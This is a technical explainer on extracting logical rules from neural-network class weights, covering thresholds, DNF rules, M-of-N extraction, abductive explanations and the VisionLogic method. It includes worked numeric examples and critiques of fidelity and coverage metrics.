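# Extracting logical rules from a neural network's class weights: thresholds, conjunctions and disjunctions over features

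## From class weights to logical rules: terms and a worked example

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list, such as jay, fox or church. It does this by arithmetic on a very large set of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from those numbers. Rule extraction tries to restate what the network does as logical rules, for example "if there is a beak and there are claws, the class is bird". Researchers have worked on it since the late 1980s. Rules are appealing because they leave the reader little to interpret. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) compares them with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. The viewer of a saliency map has to put the explanation into words ("it was the ears"), while a rule already states it.

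Early methods worked through a whole network layer by layer, which becomes unmanageable as networks grow. A less ambitious approach starts at the last layer, where the arithmetic fits on one line.

### How the last layer picks a class

By the time an input reaches the last layer, the earlier layers have turned it into a list of numbers. Each entry in the list is a feature, and its value for a particular input is the feature's activation. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the list has 2,048 entries. The last layer holds one weight for every pairing of a feature with a class, plus one extra number per class, the bias. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VISIONLOGIC*, the leading recent example of rules built on last-layer features, write the score of class k as

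score of class k = b_k + W_k1·z_1 + W_k2·z_2 + … + W_kd·z_d

where z_j is the activation of feature j, W_kj is that feature's weight for class k, b_k is the bias and d is the number of features. The class with the highest score wins. The weights stay the same for every input; only the activations change.

Each product W_kj·z_j is a contribution, the amount that feature j adds to or subtracts from the score of class k on this input. Even a feature with a huge weight contributes nothing to a picture on which its activation is zero. The table of all contributions, features by classes, is the contribution matrix, which can be computed for a single input or averaged over many. For any input, a class's contributions plus its bias equal its score exactly.

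The network picks the class with the highest score, so a large contribution to one class's score doesn't guarantee that the class wins. If a feature for pointed ears has weight 2 for both fox and wolf, it raises both scores equally and doesn't affect which of the two is higher. A feature changes the gap between two classes' scores by the difference between its weights for them, multiplied by its activation.

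### Features and concepts

A rule about "feature 1878" is useful only to someone who knows what feature 1878 stands for. A concept is a property that people can name, and a feature may or may not correspond to one. Geng and colleagues masked parts of images and checked which features switched off. Feature 489 of their ResNet tracked birds' beaks, in jays, vultures and kites. Feature 1878 tracked both the ears of foxes and the tops of churches, possibly because both are triangular. Feature 170 also tracked fox ears. Grounding means tying a feature's true-or-false state to something recognisable in the input, and it is a separate task from finding the rule.

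One can also train a network to use named features. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and wrote it as f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to concept values and f maps those values to a class. They tested it on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. For the birds, f was a single linear layer. The last-layer formula therefore applies unchanged, but z_j now stands for a concept such as "has black wings", and its weight for crow is how much black wings count towards that class.

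Training such a model requires concept labels as well as class labels. Koh and colleagues compared three schedules: learning f and g separately, learning g and then fitting f to its outputs, and learning both at once on a loss that adds λ times the concept error to the class error. Joint training misclassified 19.9% of the bird test photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and about 24% for the other two schedules. On the x-rays, all three did slightly better than the ordinary network. The bird models got about 3% of the attributes wrong, while a linear classifier on an ordinary network's features got 9.3% wrong. This is fair evidence that a network does not automatically represent concepts in an easily readable form without being trained to.

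Labelling every image is expensive. In its overview of the field, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an alternative in which a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, replaces the human labeller. The last step is usually still linear. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), for instance, an image network with fixed weights feeds a layer of named concepts, and a sparse linear classifier (one with most of its weights at zero) picks the class.

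Concept leakage is a subtler problem. The concept layer usually outputs graded values, such as 0.83 instead of a plain yes, and these can carry extra information about the class. The last layer then relies on that information instead of on the concept. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that this weakens both the meaning of the concepts and the effect of correcting them. When such a model is turned into rules, the label "black wings" may mislead, and rounding 0.83 to "true" discards the part of the number that the last layer was using.

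### Thresholds, predicates and the form of a rule

Logical rules are built from statements that are either true or false, so each feature must be given a cut-off, called its threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the statement "feature 1 is at least 0.5" is a predicate, which is true for some inputs and false for the rest. Where a network also uses strongly negative activations, a predicate can instead have the form "feature 1 is at most −0.5". NOT reverses a predicate. AND joins predicates into a conjunction, which is true only if all of them are true, and OR joins statements into a disjunction, which is true if at least one of them is.

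Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, a companion method with the same first author as VisionLogic, give the standard shape of a finished rule. A conjunction of predicates is a clause, and the rule is an OR of clauses:

(p1 AND p2) OR (p3 AND NOT p4), so the class is c

This shape is disjunctive normal form, or DNF. If any one clause holds, the whole rule holds.

DNF suits the purpose because it can combine rules for single inputs. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two photographs. One shows only a face, and its explanation could be "nose AND lips, so human". The other shows a person from behind, and its explanation could be "feet AND hair AND ears, so human". Each explanation is a local rule, which applies to one input. Joined by OR, they form a class rule, meant for every input that the network assigns to the class. Boolean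 algebra can then shorten the result. For example, "(person AND nose) OR (NOT person AND nose)" simplifies to "nose". Rules can also expose faults in the training data. If the rule for wolf is "snow AND tree", the training photographs probably had too many wolves in snowy woods.

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses one definition for both local and class rules, in which an explanation is a simple model that closely matches the network on some region of inputs. The region for a local rule is a single input, perhaps with its near neighbours, while the region for a class rule is far larger. The definition has to include simplicity because a list of every training image with the network's answer would match the network perfectly on those images without explaining anything.

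### Three features, two awkward inputs

Take a network that decides between "bird" and "not bird" from three features, f1, f2 and f3, with weights 2, 2 and 1. Bird wins when

2·f1 + 2·f2 + 1·f3 > 2.5

This is the last-layer formula with a bias of −2.5 for bird and a score of zero for the alternative. (Older papers often call the 2.5 a threshold too, as Zhang and colleagues mention. It is a cut-off on the whole sum, and confusing it with the cut-off on a single feature makes the rest of the example unreadable.)

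Suppose that each feature can only be 0 or 1. No single feature is enough, since the strongest adds only 2. Any pair is: f1 with f2 gives 4, and f3 with either of the others gives 3. So the network's answer is "bird" exactly when at least two of the three features are true, or in DNF:

(f1 AND f2) OR (f1 AND f3) OR (f2 AND f3)

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) uses the same equivalence with a NOT inside it, so that "at least two of a, NOT b, c" expands into three two-part clauses. In the worked example, the rule and the network agree on all eight possible inputs, but the rule loses the relative sizes of the weights. The weights make f3 count half as much as f1, while the rule treats all three features alike. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 with a cut-off of 1.5 would have produced the same rule. Because the features are 0 or 1, this difference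 doesn't affect the classification of any input.

Activations in a real network are seldom 0 or 1. Give every feature a threshold of 0.5, keep the rule, and try four inputs:

| Activations (f1, f2, f3) | Weighted sum | Network | Features that count as true | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 3.3 | bird | f1 | not bird |
| (0.6, 0.6, 0) | 2.4 | not bird | f1, f2 | bird |
| (1, 1, 1) | 5.0 | bird | f1, f2, f3 | bird |
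| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | not bird | none | not bird |

On the first input, f1 alone contributes 2.8, which exceeds 2.5. The predicate "f1 is at least 0.5" doesn't capture this strength, because it is true whether f1 is 1.4 or 0.5. On the second input, f1 and f2 are both just over the 0.5 threshold and contribute 1.2 each, for a total of 2.4, slightly below 2.5.

No single threshold shared by all the features can fix both inputs. The first input needs at least two true features, which requires a threshold of 0.2 or lower, and the second needs fewer than two, which requires a threshold above 0.6. Separate thresholds of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5 fix both inputs, but the rule then misclassifies (0.6, 1.2, 0), which has a weighted sum of 3.6. The network's boundary is slanted because a surplus in one feature can offset a shortfall in another, while a rule with one threshold per feature can only produce a boundary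 with square corners.

### Fidelity, accuracy and coverage

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rule gives the same answer as the network. It is 50% for the four inputs in the table and 0% for the first two alone.

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which an answer matches the true label, and it is measured separately for the network and the rule. Suppose the first input shows a bird and the second does not. The network is then right on both inputs and the rule is wrong on both. If the two labels were swapped, the rule would have perfect accuracy on the pair and the network would have zero, but fidelity is zero in both cases.

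Fidelity and accuracy also differ in real results. Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees, which can be rewritten as rules, from several networks. On a heart-disease dataset, the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases and was right on 81.8%. On a task of recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene), accuracy was higher than fidelity, at 87.6% against 85.7%. The network there was right 90.6% of the time. With only two possible answers, either the tree or the network is right whenever they disagree, so the figures imply that only the tree was right on just under 6% of the sequences and only the network on just under 9%. The tree is therefore nearly as accurate as the network, even though it misrepresents the network's answer on about one sequence in seven.

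*CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025), which compared six rule extractors on eight datasets, includes an example of the opposite case. On the abalone data, which has 29 classes, the rules from C4.5-PANE had a fidelity of 0.866 but an accuracy of 0.265. Their accuracy was low because they closely copied a network whose own accuracy was 0.267. An ordinary decision tree in the same comparison reached a fidelity of 1.0 on every dataset. This is hard to interpret, because Kopanja and colleagues built the extractors' models from the test data and the network's answers to it, and a tree can memorise those answers. Fidelity is most informative when measured on inputs that were not used to make the rules.

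Coverage is the share of inputs to which a rule set applies. "Bird if two of three, otherwise not bird" covers every input, but a set with a separate rule for each class may not. For example, a set might contain the rules "if f1 AND f2, bird" and "if NOT f1 AND NOT f2, not bird". The input (1.4, 0.2, 0.1) makes f1 true and f2 false, so neither rule applies, and coverage over the table is three in four. The fidelity of this rule set is two in three over the covered inputs and two in four over all inputs, so a fidelity figure means little without its denominator. For REFNE, another extractor, Kopanja and colleagues report a coverage of 0.488 on the abalone data and a fidelity of 0.252 over all samples, which works out to about half of the covered samples. They attribute the low coverage to REFNE's limit of three features per rule.

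A rule set can also look better than it is when it covers only some of the samples. *Bern2Edge* (2026) reports rules extracted from five networks trained on Adult, a standard set of census records. Compact rule sets covered 77.6–89.5% of test samples and were right on 85.9–87.2% of those, while the networks were right on about 84.5% of all samples. The paper concludes that the rules discriminate at least as well as the network on the samples they cover. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the covered samples may be easier than the rest. A fair comparison would use the network's accuracy on the same samples. Raising coverage to 89.9–95.8% required more rules and reduced accuracy on the covered samples to 84.5–86.3%.

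### Where the rules come from

The rule in the worked example was derived from the weights by finding combinations of features that are enough to assign the class. Zhang and colleagues use the term "decompositional" for methods like this one, which use the network's internals. The conversion from weights to rules can be exact when every feature is 0 or 1, but the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of features.

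Other methods fit rules to activations. They treat the features as a table of data, with one row per input, and look for thresholds and clauses associated with each class. In NeuroLogic, Geng and colleagues choose each threshold by how cleanly it separates a class's inputs from all the others, without using the weights. Such a rule can have high fidelity and still misdescribe the computation, because a feature can correlate with a class even when its weight for that class is close to zero. VisionLogic combines the two approaches. It selects features by their contributions, which depend on the weights, but takes its thresholds from observed activations.

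Another approach is to train a network with logical rules built in. In *LogicCBMs*, Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025) argue for this by pointing to a limit of weighted sums. An arctic fox has white fur or brown fur, depending on conditions, but not both. For true-or-false features, no two weights and cut-off t can express that rule. Each colour alone must be enough, so each weight must exceed t. Having neither colour must give a sum of zero that does not exceed t, so t is at least zero. The two weights together then also exceed t, so the rule wrongly accepts an animal with both colours. (With three or more classes the limit is looser, because a class can win in a band between two rivals.) The researchers add a layer of trainable logic gates between the concepts and the classes, although a weighted sum of the gates' outputs still determines the final choice. *Learning Concept-Driven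 Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (2025) goes further towards pure logic, with layers whose nodes are ANDs and ORs over concepts. Their connections are either present or absent, so one can read the rule directly from them. Both methods require training a new network, and the rules explain that network rather than the one already in use.

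## Converting a weighted sum exactly: M-of-N rules and sufficient conditions

The earliest rule extractors worked on small networks whose units were almost always fully on or fully off. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a cut-off, and a class score in the last layer is the same kind of sum. If every input is 0 or 1, each connection adds either its whole weight or nothing to the total. Extracting a rule then means finding sets of inputs that push the total over the cut-off whatever values the other inputs have.

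Trying every set of conditions produces a long list of rules. Saito and Nakano ran such a search in 1988 and allowed at most four conditions per rule, but still obtained more than 400 rules for just one of their network's 23 outputs, as Towell and Shavlik report in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993).

### Splitting the weights by sign

Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, introduced the KT algorithm, which shortens the search by using the sign of each weight. An input with a positive weight can only help switch the unit on, and one with a negative weight can only hinder it, so a rule for "on" never needs to require the absence of the first or the presence of the second. Without this observation, each of n inputs could appear in a rule as it stands, negated, or not at all, which gives 3^n combinations. The sign rules out one of the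 three options, leaving 2^n. For 20 inputs, that is about one million combinations instead of 3.5 billion.

Zhang and colleagues give the steps:

1. Divide the inputs into those with positive weights and those with negative weights.
2. Find every combination of positive inputs that passes the cut-off while all the negative inputs are off.
3. For each of these combinations, switch the negative inputs on and find which of them must be off for the total to stay above the cut-off.
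4. Join the positive inputs and the negated negative inputs with AND.

To see this at work, add a fourth feature with weight −1, perhaps one for fur, to the three-feature bird network. Bird now wins when

2·f1 + 2·f2 + 1·f3 − 1·f4 > 2.5

As before, any two of the positive features are enough while f4 is off. With f4 on, f1 and f2 still total 3, so that pair needs no further condition. The pair f1 and f3 drops from 3 to 2 and fails, as does f2 with f3, so both need f4 to be off. The finished rule is

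(f1 AND f2) OR (f1 AND f3 AND NOT f4) OR (f2 AND f3 AND NOT f4)

KT finds rules for "not bird" in the same way, but with the roles of the two groups of inputs swapped. In a network with several layers, it finds rules for each unit and then substitutes them into one another until only the network's inputs remain. Fu tested KT on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors.

The size of the search still doubles with every added input. In practice KT also limits the number of conditions per rule, which saves time but can miss some rules. Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, later ordered the possible inputs so that they could skip parts of the search. They proved that their method is sound, meaning that every extracted rule is true of the network, but proved completeness (no missing rules) only for a restricted class of networks that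 they call regular. Even with these methods, a search over the 2,048 features of ResNet-50 is infeasible.

### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik noticed that searches like KT's tend to produce long lists of nearly identical rules. In one of their examples, B, C and D have equal weights and E has the same weight with a minus sign. The search returns four conjunctions, which together mean "at least 3 of {B, C, D, NOT E}". They therefore searched directly for rules of the form "at least M of these N". An AND is the case where M equals N, and an OR is the case where M is 1.

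Their method has six steps:

1. **Cluster.** Merge the two closest groups of weights, again and again, until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other.
2. **Average.** Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
3. **Eliminate.** Drop groups that can never change whether the total passes the cut-off, and groups that never matter for classifying a training example.
4. **Refit.** Keep the weights fixed and retrain only the cut-offs, because the earlier steps may have changed when each unit switches on.
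5. **Extract.** Write each unit as a rule that counts the true inputs in each group and multiplies the count by the group's weight.
6. **Simplify.** Replace the weighted counts with plain M-of-N statements where possible.

One of their examples has seven connections, which form a group of four with average weight 1.1 and a group of three with average weight 6.1. One large weight plus all four small ones adds up to 10.5, and two large weights alone add up to 12.2. If the cut-off lies between these totals, the small weights never change the result, so they can be dropped, leaving the rule "at least 2 of 3".

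Simplification doesn't always go so well. Towell and Shavlik show how the rule

5.1 × (number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y, Z) > 10

becomes three statements: two of the first group; one of the first group with two of the second; or all three of the second. If a rule would need more than five such statements, the method leaves it as a weighted sum. In the rules that they published for recognising promoters, five of the eight rules describing the two binding sites are still weighted sums.

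They compared the method with their own version of the subset search on promoters and on splice junctions, the points where cells cut superfluous stretches out of a DNA sequence. The subset search produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, while the published M-of-N set for promoters has nine. The M-of-N rules had a fidelity of 99% on promoters and 93% on splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for the subset search. These figures come from the training examples, so they may overstate the fidelity of both methods. The M-of-N rules were also far better at reproducing the network's correct answers than its mistakes. On splice junctions, they matched 95% of the correct answers and 31% of the mistakes, so someone using the rules to explain a mistake would usually find that they gave a different answer from the network's.

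Step 5 extracts rules from the network exactly, but steps 1 to 4 have already altered that network. How much they alter it depends on the weights. Towell and Shavlik built their networks from textbook rules about DNA before training them, and the trained weights tended to fall into loose clusters, which helps keep the alteration small. The weights in an ordinary last layer may not cluster this way.

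### How large an exact rule gets

An M-of-N rule is short, but writing it as an OR of ANDs takes one conjunction for every way of choosing M items from N. A "5 of 10" rule becomes 252 conjunctions, a "10 of 20" rule becomes 184,756 with ten predicates each, and a "20 of 40" rule becomes about 138 billion.

No equivalent list of clauses is shorter. There are 184,756 inputs on which exactly ten of the twenty features are true. A clause that accepted two of these inputs could require only the features true in both, and there are fewer than ten of those. It would then also accept an input with only those features true, which the network rejects. Each of the 184,756 inputs therefore needs its own clause.

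The M-of-N notation avoids this length by counting, which is fairly easy to follow. It stops helping when the weights are all different, because there are no groups to count. *Multi-Channel Parallel Adaptation Theory for Rule Discovery* describes a method that skips the search. It scales the weights so that the largest has size 1, keeps every input whose weight passes a chosen limit, and joins the kept inputs with AND. This takes time proportional to the number of weights. However, the method relies on a network that combines evidence with a special formula. On the plain sum of the three-feature bird network, a limit of 0.6 would keep f1 and f2 and miss the other two pairs.

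### M-of-N rules in convolutional networks

Most of this work was done on small networks. Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, listed fourteen extraction methods, only one of which was designed for deep networks. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, returned to M-of-N rules to find out which layers of an image network such rules could describe.

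Since activations in these networks aren't 0 or 1, the method first needs thresholds. For the unit to be explained, it picks the threshold most informative about the network's predicted label. For each input to that unit, it picks the threshold most informative about whether the unit is on. It puts a NOT in front of inputs with negative weights and ranks all the inputs by the absolute value of their weights. Then it tests "at least M of the top N" for every M and N, which is manageable because the number of candidates grows with the square of the number of inputs. This finds the best M-of-N rule if every combination of input values can occur, but it may not if the inputs are correlated.

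The search returns the candidate with the lowest value of

error + β × complexity

The error is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree. Complexity depends on M × C(N, M), the number of predicates in the rule's DNF, where C(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M items from N. Odense and d'Avila Garcez divide the logarithm of this predicate count by the logarithm of the largest count possible for the layer, so complexity runs from 0 to 1. A higher β favours shorter rules. For one first-layer unit in a network trained on pictures of clothing, raising β changed the best rule from "5 of 13" to "3 of 4" and then to a single predicate, which had about five times the error of the first rule.

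The layers differed a great deal. The main experiments used networks with two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and a final classification layer, all trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The layer of 128 units was the hardest to describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many of its inputs matter too little to earn a place in a rule but have a sizeable effect together. The final layer was the easiest:

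| Dataset | Fidelity, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0 | Fidelity, β = 0.1 | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti (faces) | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| MNIST (digits) | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |

In the MNIST row, giving up 0.9 points of fidelity reduces the complexity from 0.7 to 0.06. With 128 features, a complexity of 0.7 corresponds to a DNF with roughly 10^27 predicates, which is too many to write out. A complexity of 0.06 corresponds to a readable DNF with about 200 predicates, the size of "3 of 8" or "3 of 9" written out.

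The fidelity figures are less impressive than they look, however, because each rule concerns one class, and a rule that always output "no" for one digit out of ten would already agree with the network about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained the earlier layers as an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its own input) and added the final layer afterwards, they found no accurate rules for that layer at any complexity. Fidelity can also drop sharply on unusual inputs. The researchers altered 1,000 digit images so that the network misclassified every one. The most complex rules, which had 99.6% fidelity on ordinary digits, still classified 376 of the altered images correctly. That is welcome if the aim is a sturdier classifier, but it means the rules disagreed with the network on at least 37.6% of those images.

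### Abductive explanations

If the full rule is too long, one can extract only the part that covers a single input. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the network's prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set must be minimal, meaning that removing any feature breaks the guarantee. For example, "f1 AND f2" is an abductive explanation for any input to the four-feature bird network in which both features are true. KT's clauses are abductive explanations, and the complete rule joins all of them with OR.

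Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, who use the older name "prime implicant explanations", point out that these explanations are in general intractable to find and can be prohibitively large. Linear classifiers are an exception, because the worst case is easy to work out. Let δ_j be feature j's weight for the predicted class minus its weight for a rival class. For features that are 0 or 1, the smallest lead that the predicted class can have over the rival is

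(difference in biases) + (sum of δ_j·z_j over the fixed features) + (sum of min(0, δ_j) over the free features)

A free feature that favours the predicted class counts as 0, and one that favours the rival counts as 1. If the result is positive for every rival, the fixed features are sufficient.

To find a minimal set, start with every feature fixed and try to free them one at a time. Take the four-feature network and the input (1, 1, 1, 0), where the sum must stay above 2.5:

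| Feature to free | Worst case | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | f1 = 0 | 3 | stays free |
| f2 | f1 = 0, f2 = 0 | 1 | fixed again |
| f3 | f1 = 0, f3 = 0 | 2 | fixed again |
| f4 | f1 = 0, f4 = 1 | 2 | fixed again |

The explanation is "f2 AND f3 AND NOT f4". One pass is enough because freeing more features can only lower the worst case, so a feature that fails once would fail again later. The order of testing does affect the result, and starting from f4 and working backwards gives the shorter explanation "f1 AND f2". Both explanations are minimal, meaning that no condition can be removed from either, but only the second is the smallest possible.

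An easier test is to set the remaining features to zero and check that the prediction stays the same, which is how the revised version of VisionLogic selects features. On the same input, f2 and f3 pass this test with a sum of 3, but they don't guarantee the prediction, since switching f4 on lowers the sum to 2. Azzolin and colleagues show that this weaker test can produce identical explanations for different classifiers. Their example uses two classifiers of graphs (sets of nodes joined by edges). One accepts any graph that has an edge, and the other accepts only graphs in which every node has an edge. For any graph that both accept, a single edge on its own is enough to reproduce either answer, so the smallest explanations are identical.

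With real activations, the worst case for a free feature depends on the lowest and highest values it can take. In many networks, activations have no upper limit, so a free feature that favours a rival class could outweigh any lead. The guarantee therefore holds only within the bounds chosen for the activations.

### Class rules built from abductive explanations

Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, built class rules from such explanations. Their classifier, Simple Graph Convolution, assigns a topic to each paper in a citation network. It combines a paper's words with those of papers up to two citation links away, then applies one set of class weights. Each word in each nearby paper therefore contributes a fixed amount, the connection strength multiplied by the word's class weight, so the worst-case calculation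 applies directly.

The method first computes an abductive explanation for every paper, made of pairs such as "this word in that neighbouring paper". It then replaces the particular neighbour with its distance. A predicate is true if the explanation contains a given word at zero, one or two links away. Finally, it trains a decision tree on these predicates to reproduce the network's predictions. Each path through the tree becomes one clause of a class rule. Cavalcante and Rocha compared the results with LogicXGNN, an existing rule extractor for graph networks, and limited both methods to trees of depth 12:

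| Dataset | Fidelity (rules), Cavalcante and Rocha | Fidelity (rules), LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100% (6) | 100% (4) |
| Cora | 90.7% (77) | 78.6% (318) |
| Citeseer | 83.5% (72) | 76.6% (445) |
| PubMed | 99.9% (31) | 69.7% (153) |

On BAShapes, a small artificial graph, LogicXGNN matched the new method with fewer rules. On Citeseer, which has the largest vocabulary of the four, the new rules still missed about one prediction in six. The PubMed row warrants some caution because the network's own reported accuracy there is 99.9%, compared with 74.4% on Cora and 61.7% on Citeseer.

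The individual explanations are long, with a median of 32 word-and-paper pairs on Cora and 292 on PubMed, where the longest has 45,288. Their guarantee is narrower than the general definition because it covers deleting words but not adding them. The class rules are much shorter, with about eight conditions each on Cora, but they have no guarantee.

The comparison with LogicXGNN is probably uneven too. A predicate is true only if a word belongs to the paper's abductive explanation, and computing that explanation requires the network's prediction. Applying a class rule to a new paper therefore requires the very prediction that the rule is meant to reproduce. The words in an explanation tend to favour the predicted class, so some of the 90.7% on Cora may come from information about the prediction that the explanations already contain.

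## VisionLogic, first version (2025): class rules from ranked contributions

A complete search for rules over the 2,048 features of ResNet-50 is infeasible, so a method for networks of this size has to approximate. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, March 2025) presents the first version of VisionLogic, which approximates by identifying the features that contribute most to each class. It works on any image classifier that ends in a single linear layer. The researchers tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

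### From ranks to thresholds

Take one image and one class, and sort the features by their contributions. The largest contribution has rank 1. Averaging a feature's rank over many images shows how reliably it supports the class. The paper defines the most representative feature for class c as

j = the feature with the lowest average, over images x, of rank(W_cj·z_j(x))

Taken literally, this formula picks one feature per class, so at most 1,000 features could receive a threshold, but VisionLogic reports 1,944 working predicates for ResNet-50. The researchers must therefore have also matched each feature to the class in which its average rank is best, as their instructions for setting thresholds assume.

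VisionLogic ranks features separately for each class, which is a weakness. For example, the pointed-ears feature from the first section has equal weights for fox and wolf, so it could rank first in both classes.

A feature's threshold is its lowest activation among the images that the network correctly assigns to the feature's best class and for which the feature makes the largest contribution. If there are no such images, the method sets the threshold so high that the predicate is never true, and the researchers call the predicate invalid.

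The three-feature bird network from the first section, with weights 2, 2 and 1 and a cut-off of 2.5, shows what this does. Suppose that bird is the best class for all three features and that the training set contains four birds:

| Activations (f1, f2, f3) | Contributions | Sum | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 2.8, 0.4, 0.1 | 3.3 | f1 |
| (0.9, 0.5, 0.4) | 1.8, 1.0, 0.4 | 3.2 | f1 |
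| (0.8, 0.3, 0.7) | 1.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 2.9 | f1 |
| (0.6, 1.2, 0) | 1.2, 2.4, 0 | 3.6 | f2 |

The threshold for f1 is 0.8 and the threshold for f2 is 1.2. Since f3 never ranks first, it gets no working predicate. But the third image needs f3 to be classified as "bird", because without the 0.7 it adds, the sum would be 2.2 and the network would classify the image as "not bird". The threshold for f1 is also too low. An activation of 0.8 was enough on the third image only because f2 and f3 added another 1.3. An image with f1 at 0.8 and no other active features would have a sum of 1.6.

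A minimum depends on a single image, and adding training images can lower it but never raise it. In an appendix to a later version, Geng and colleagues describe a more careful procedure. They started each threshold at the 80th percentile of the feature's activations on images where that feature was among the top three contributors, then adjusted all the thresholds by gradient descent. The resulting thresholds were often close to the simple minimum. This supports the original method only mildly, because the comparison was only qualitative.

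### Two predicates for features that can be negative

The researchers applied the method to four networks. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. ViT and Swin are transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

ResNet-50 uses an activation function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, so its features are never negative. In the other three networks, features can be negative, and a negative activation multiplied by a negative weight gives a positive contribution. For example, an activation of −1.2 and a weight of −1.5 add 1.8 to the class score. A single "at least" threshold would miss this, so each feature gets two predicates:

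- The positive predicate is true if the activation is at least T+. The method sets T+ to the lowest activation among the images where the feature ranks first for its best class with a positive weight.
- The negative predicate is true if the activation is at most T−. The method sets T− to the highest activation among the images where the feature ranks first for its best class with a negative weight.

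ViT's 768 features therefore yield 1,536 possible predicates.

Geng and colleagues attribute the need for pairs to GELU, the activation function in these three networks, and say its outputs range from minus infinity to plus infinity. The lower limit is wrong, because GELU's outputs never fall below about −0.17. GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Its outputs can be negative, as Hendrycks and Gimpel noted in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), which introduced the function, but they approach zero for very negative inputs, as *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) derives.

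In the later appendix, the learned thresholds for these networks cluster near +1 and −1, and GELU alone cannot produce a −1. These values more likely come from layer normalisation, which rescales the features to a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of about one before the last layer uses them. The pairs are still needed, but for a different reason from the one in the 2025 paper.

### Joining predicates with AND and OR

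The rule for one image joins all its true predicates with AND. For one photograph of a jay, ResNet-50 gives

p669 AND p844 AND p489, so jay

where p489 is the predicate for the feature that tracks birds' beaks.

For a class rule, the method runs all the training images of the class through the network and records which predicates are true on each. The paper's example has three predicates and five images. One image has the pattern (0, 1, 1), two have (1, 1, 0) and two have (1, 0, 1). Each distinct pattern becomes a clause, and OR joins the clauses:

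(p2 AND p3) OR (p1 AND p2) OR (p1 AND p3), so the class is c

This is the "at least two of three" rule from the bird example. The five images support something narrower, however, because each has exactly two true predicates. The full description of the first pattern is "NOT p1 AND p2 AND p3", and the rule drops the "NOT p1". As a result, it accepts the pattern (1, 1, 1), which none of the five images had. (NeuroLogic keeps the negations.)

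Dropping negations does harm because, with 1,000 classes, many predicates count in favour of a rival class. A clause with nine of ResNet-50's 1,944 predicates places no condition on the other 1,935, so a clause for jay remains true even if every predicate typical of foxes is also true. So the rules for several classes can easily be true of the same image.

The rules can also be too strict. A new image satisfies a class rule only if it has every predicate in at least one training pattern. The patterns are long, averaging between 9 and 54 predicates depending on the network, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class. A new photograph of a jay may share most of its predicates with many training images of jays and still lack at least one predicate from every pattern. Geng and colleagues call this overfitting and therefore do not use exact matching to classify new images.

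### The ranking score

Their replacement starts from a list of all the predicates that appear in any training pattern of the class. The list is in order of frequency, so the predicate that is true on the most training images has rank 1. A class can explain a new image if all the image's true predicates are on the class's list. Several classes may meet this condition, and each of them gets a score:

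S(x, c) = (1 / |P(x)|) × (sum of rank_c(p) over all p in P(x))

Here P(x) is the set of predicates that are true on image x, |P(x)| is their number, and rank_c(p) is the position of p on the list for class c. The score is an average rank, and the predicted class is the one with the lowest score.

Suppose p1 and p2 are true on an image. If they hold ranks 1 and 2 in the jay list, jay scores 1.5. If they hold ranks 4 and 1 in the kite list, kite scores 2.5. The lower score wins, so the answer is jay. Ranks keep the order of the frequencies but lose their sizes. Ranks 1 and 2 could belong to predicates that are true on 90% and 89% of a class's images, or on 90% and 10%.

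Requiring every true predicate to be on the class's list reintroduces many negations. An average ResNet-50 class lists 567 of the 1,944 predicates, so its rule can explain an image only if the other 1,377 or so are all false. A single true predicate outside the list, perhaps from something in the background, rules out the correct class.

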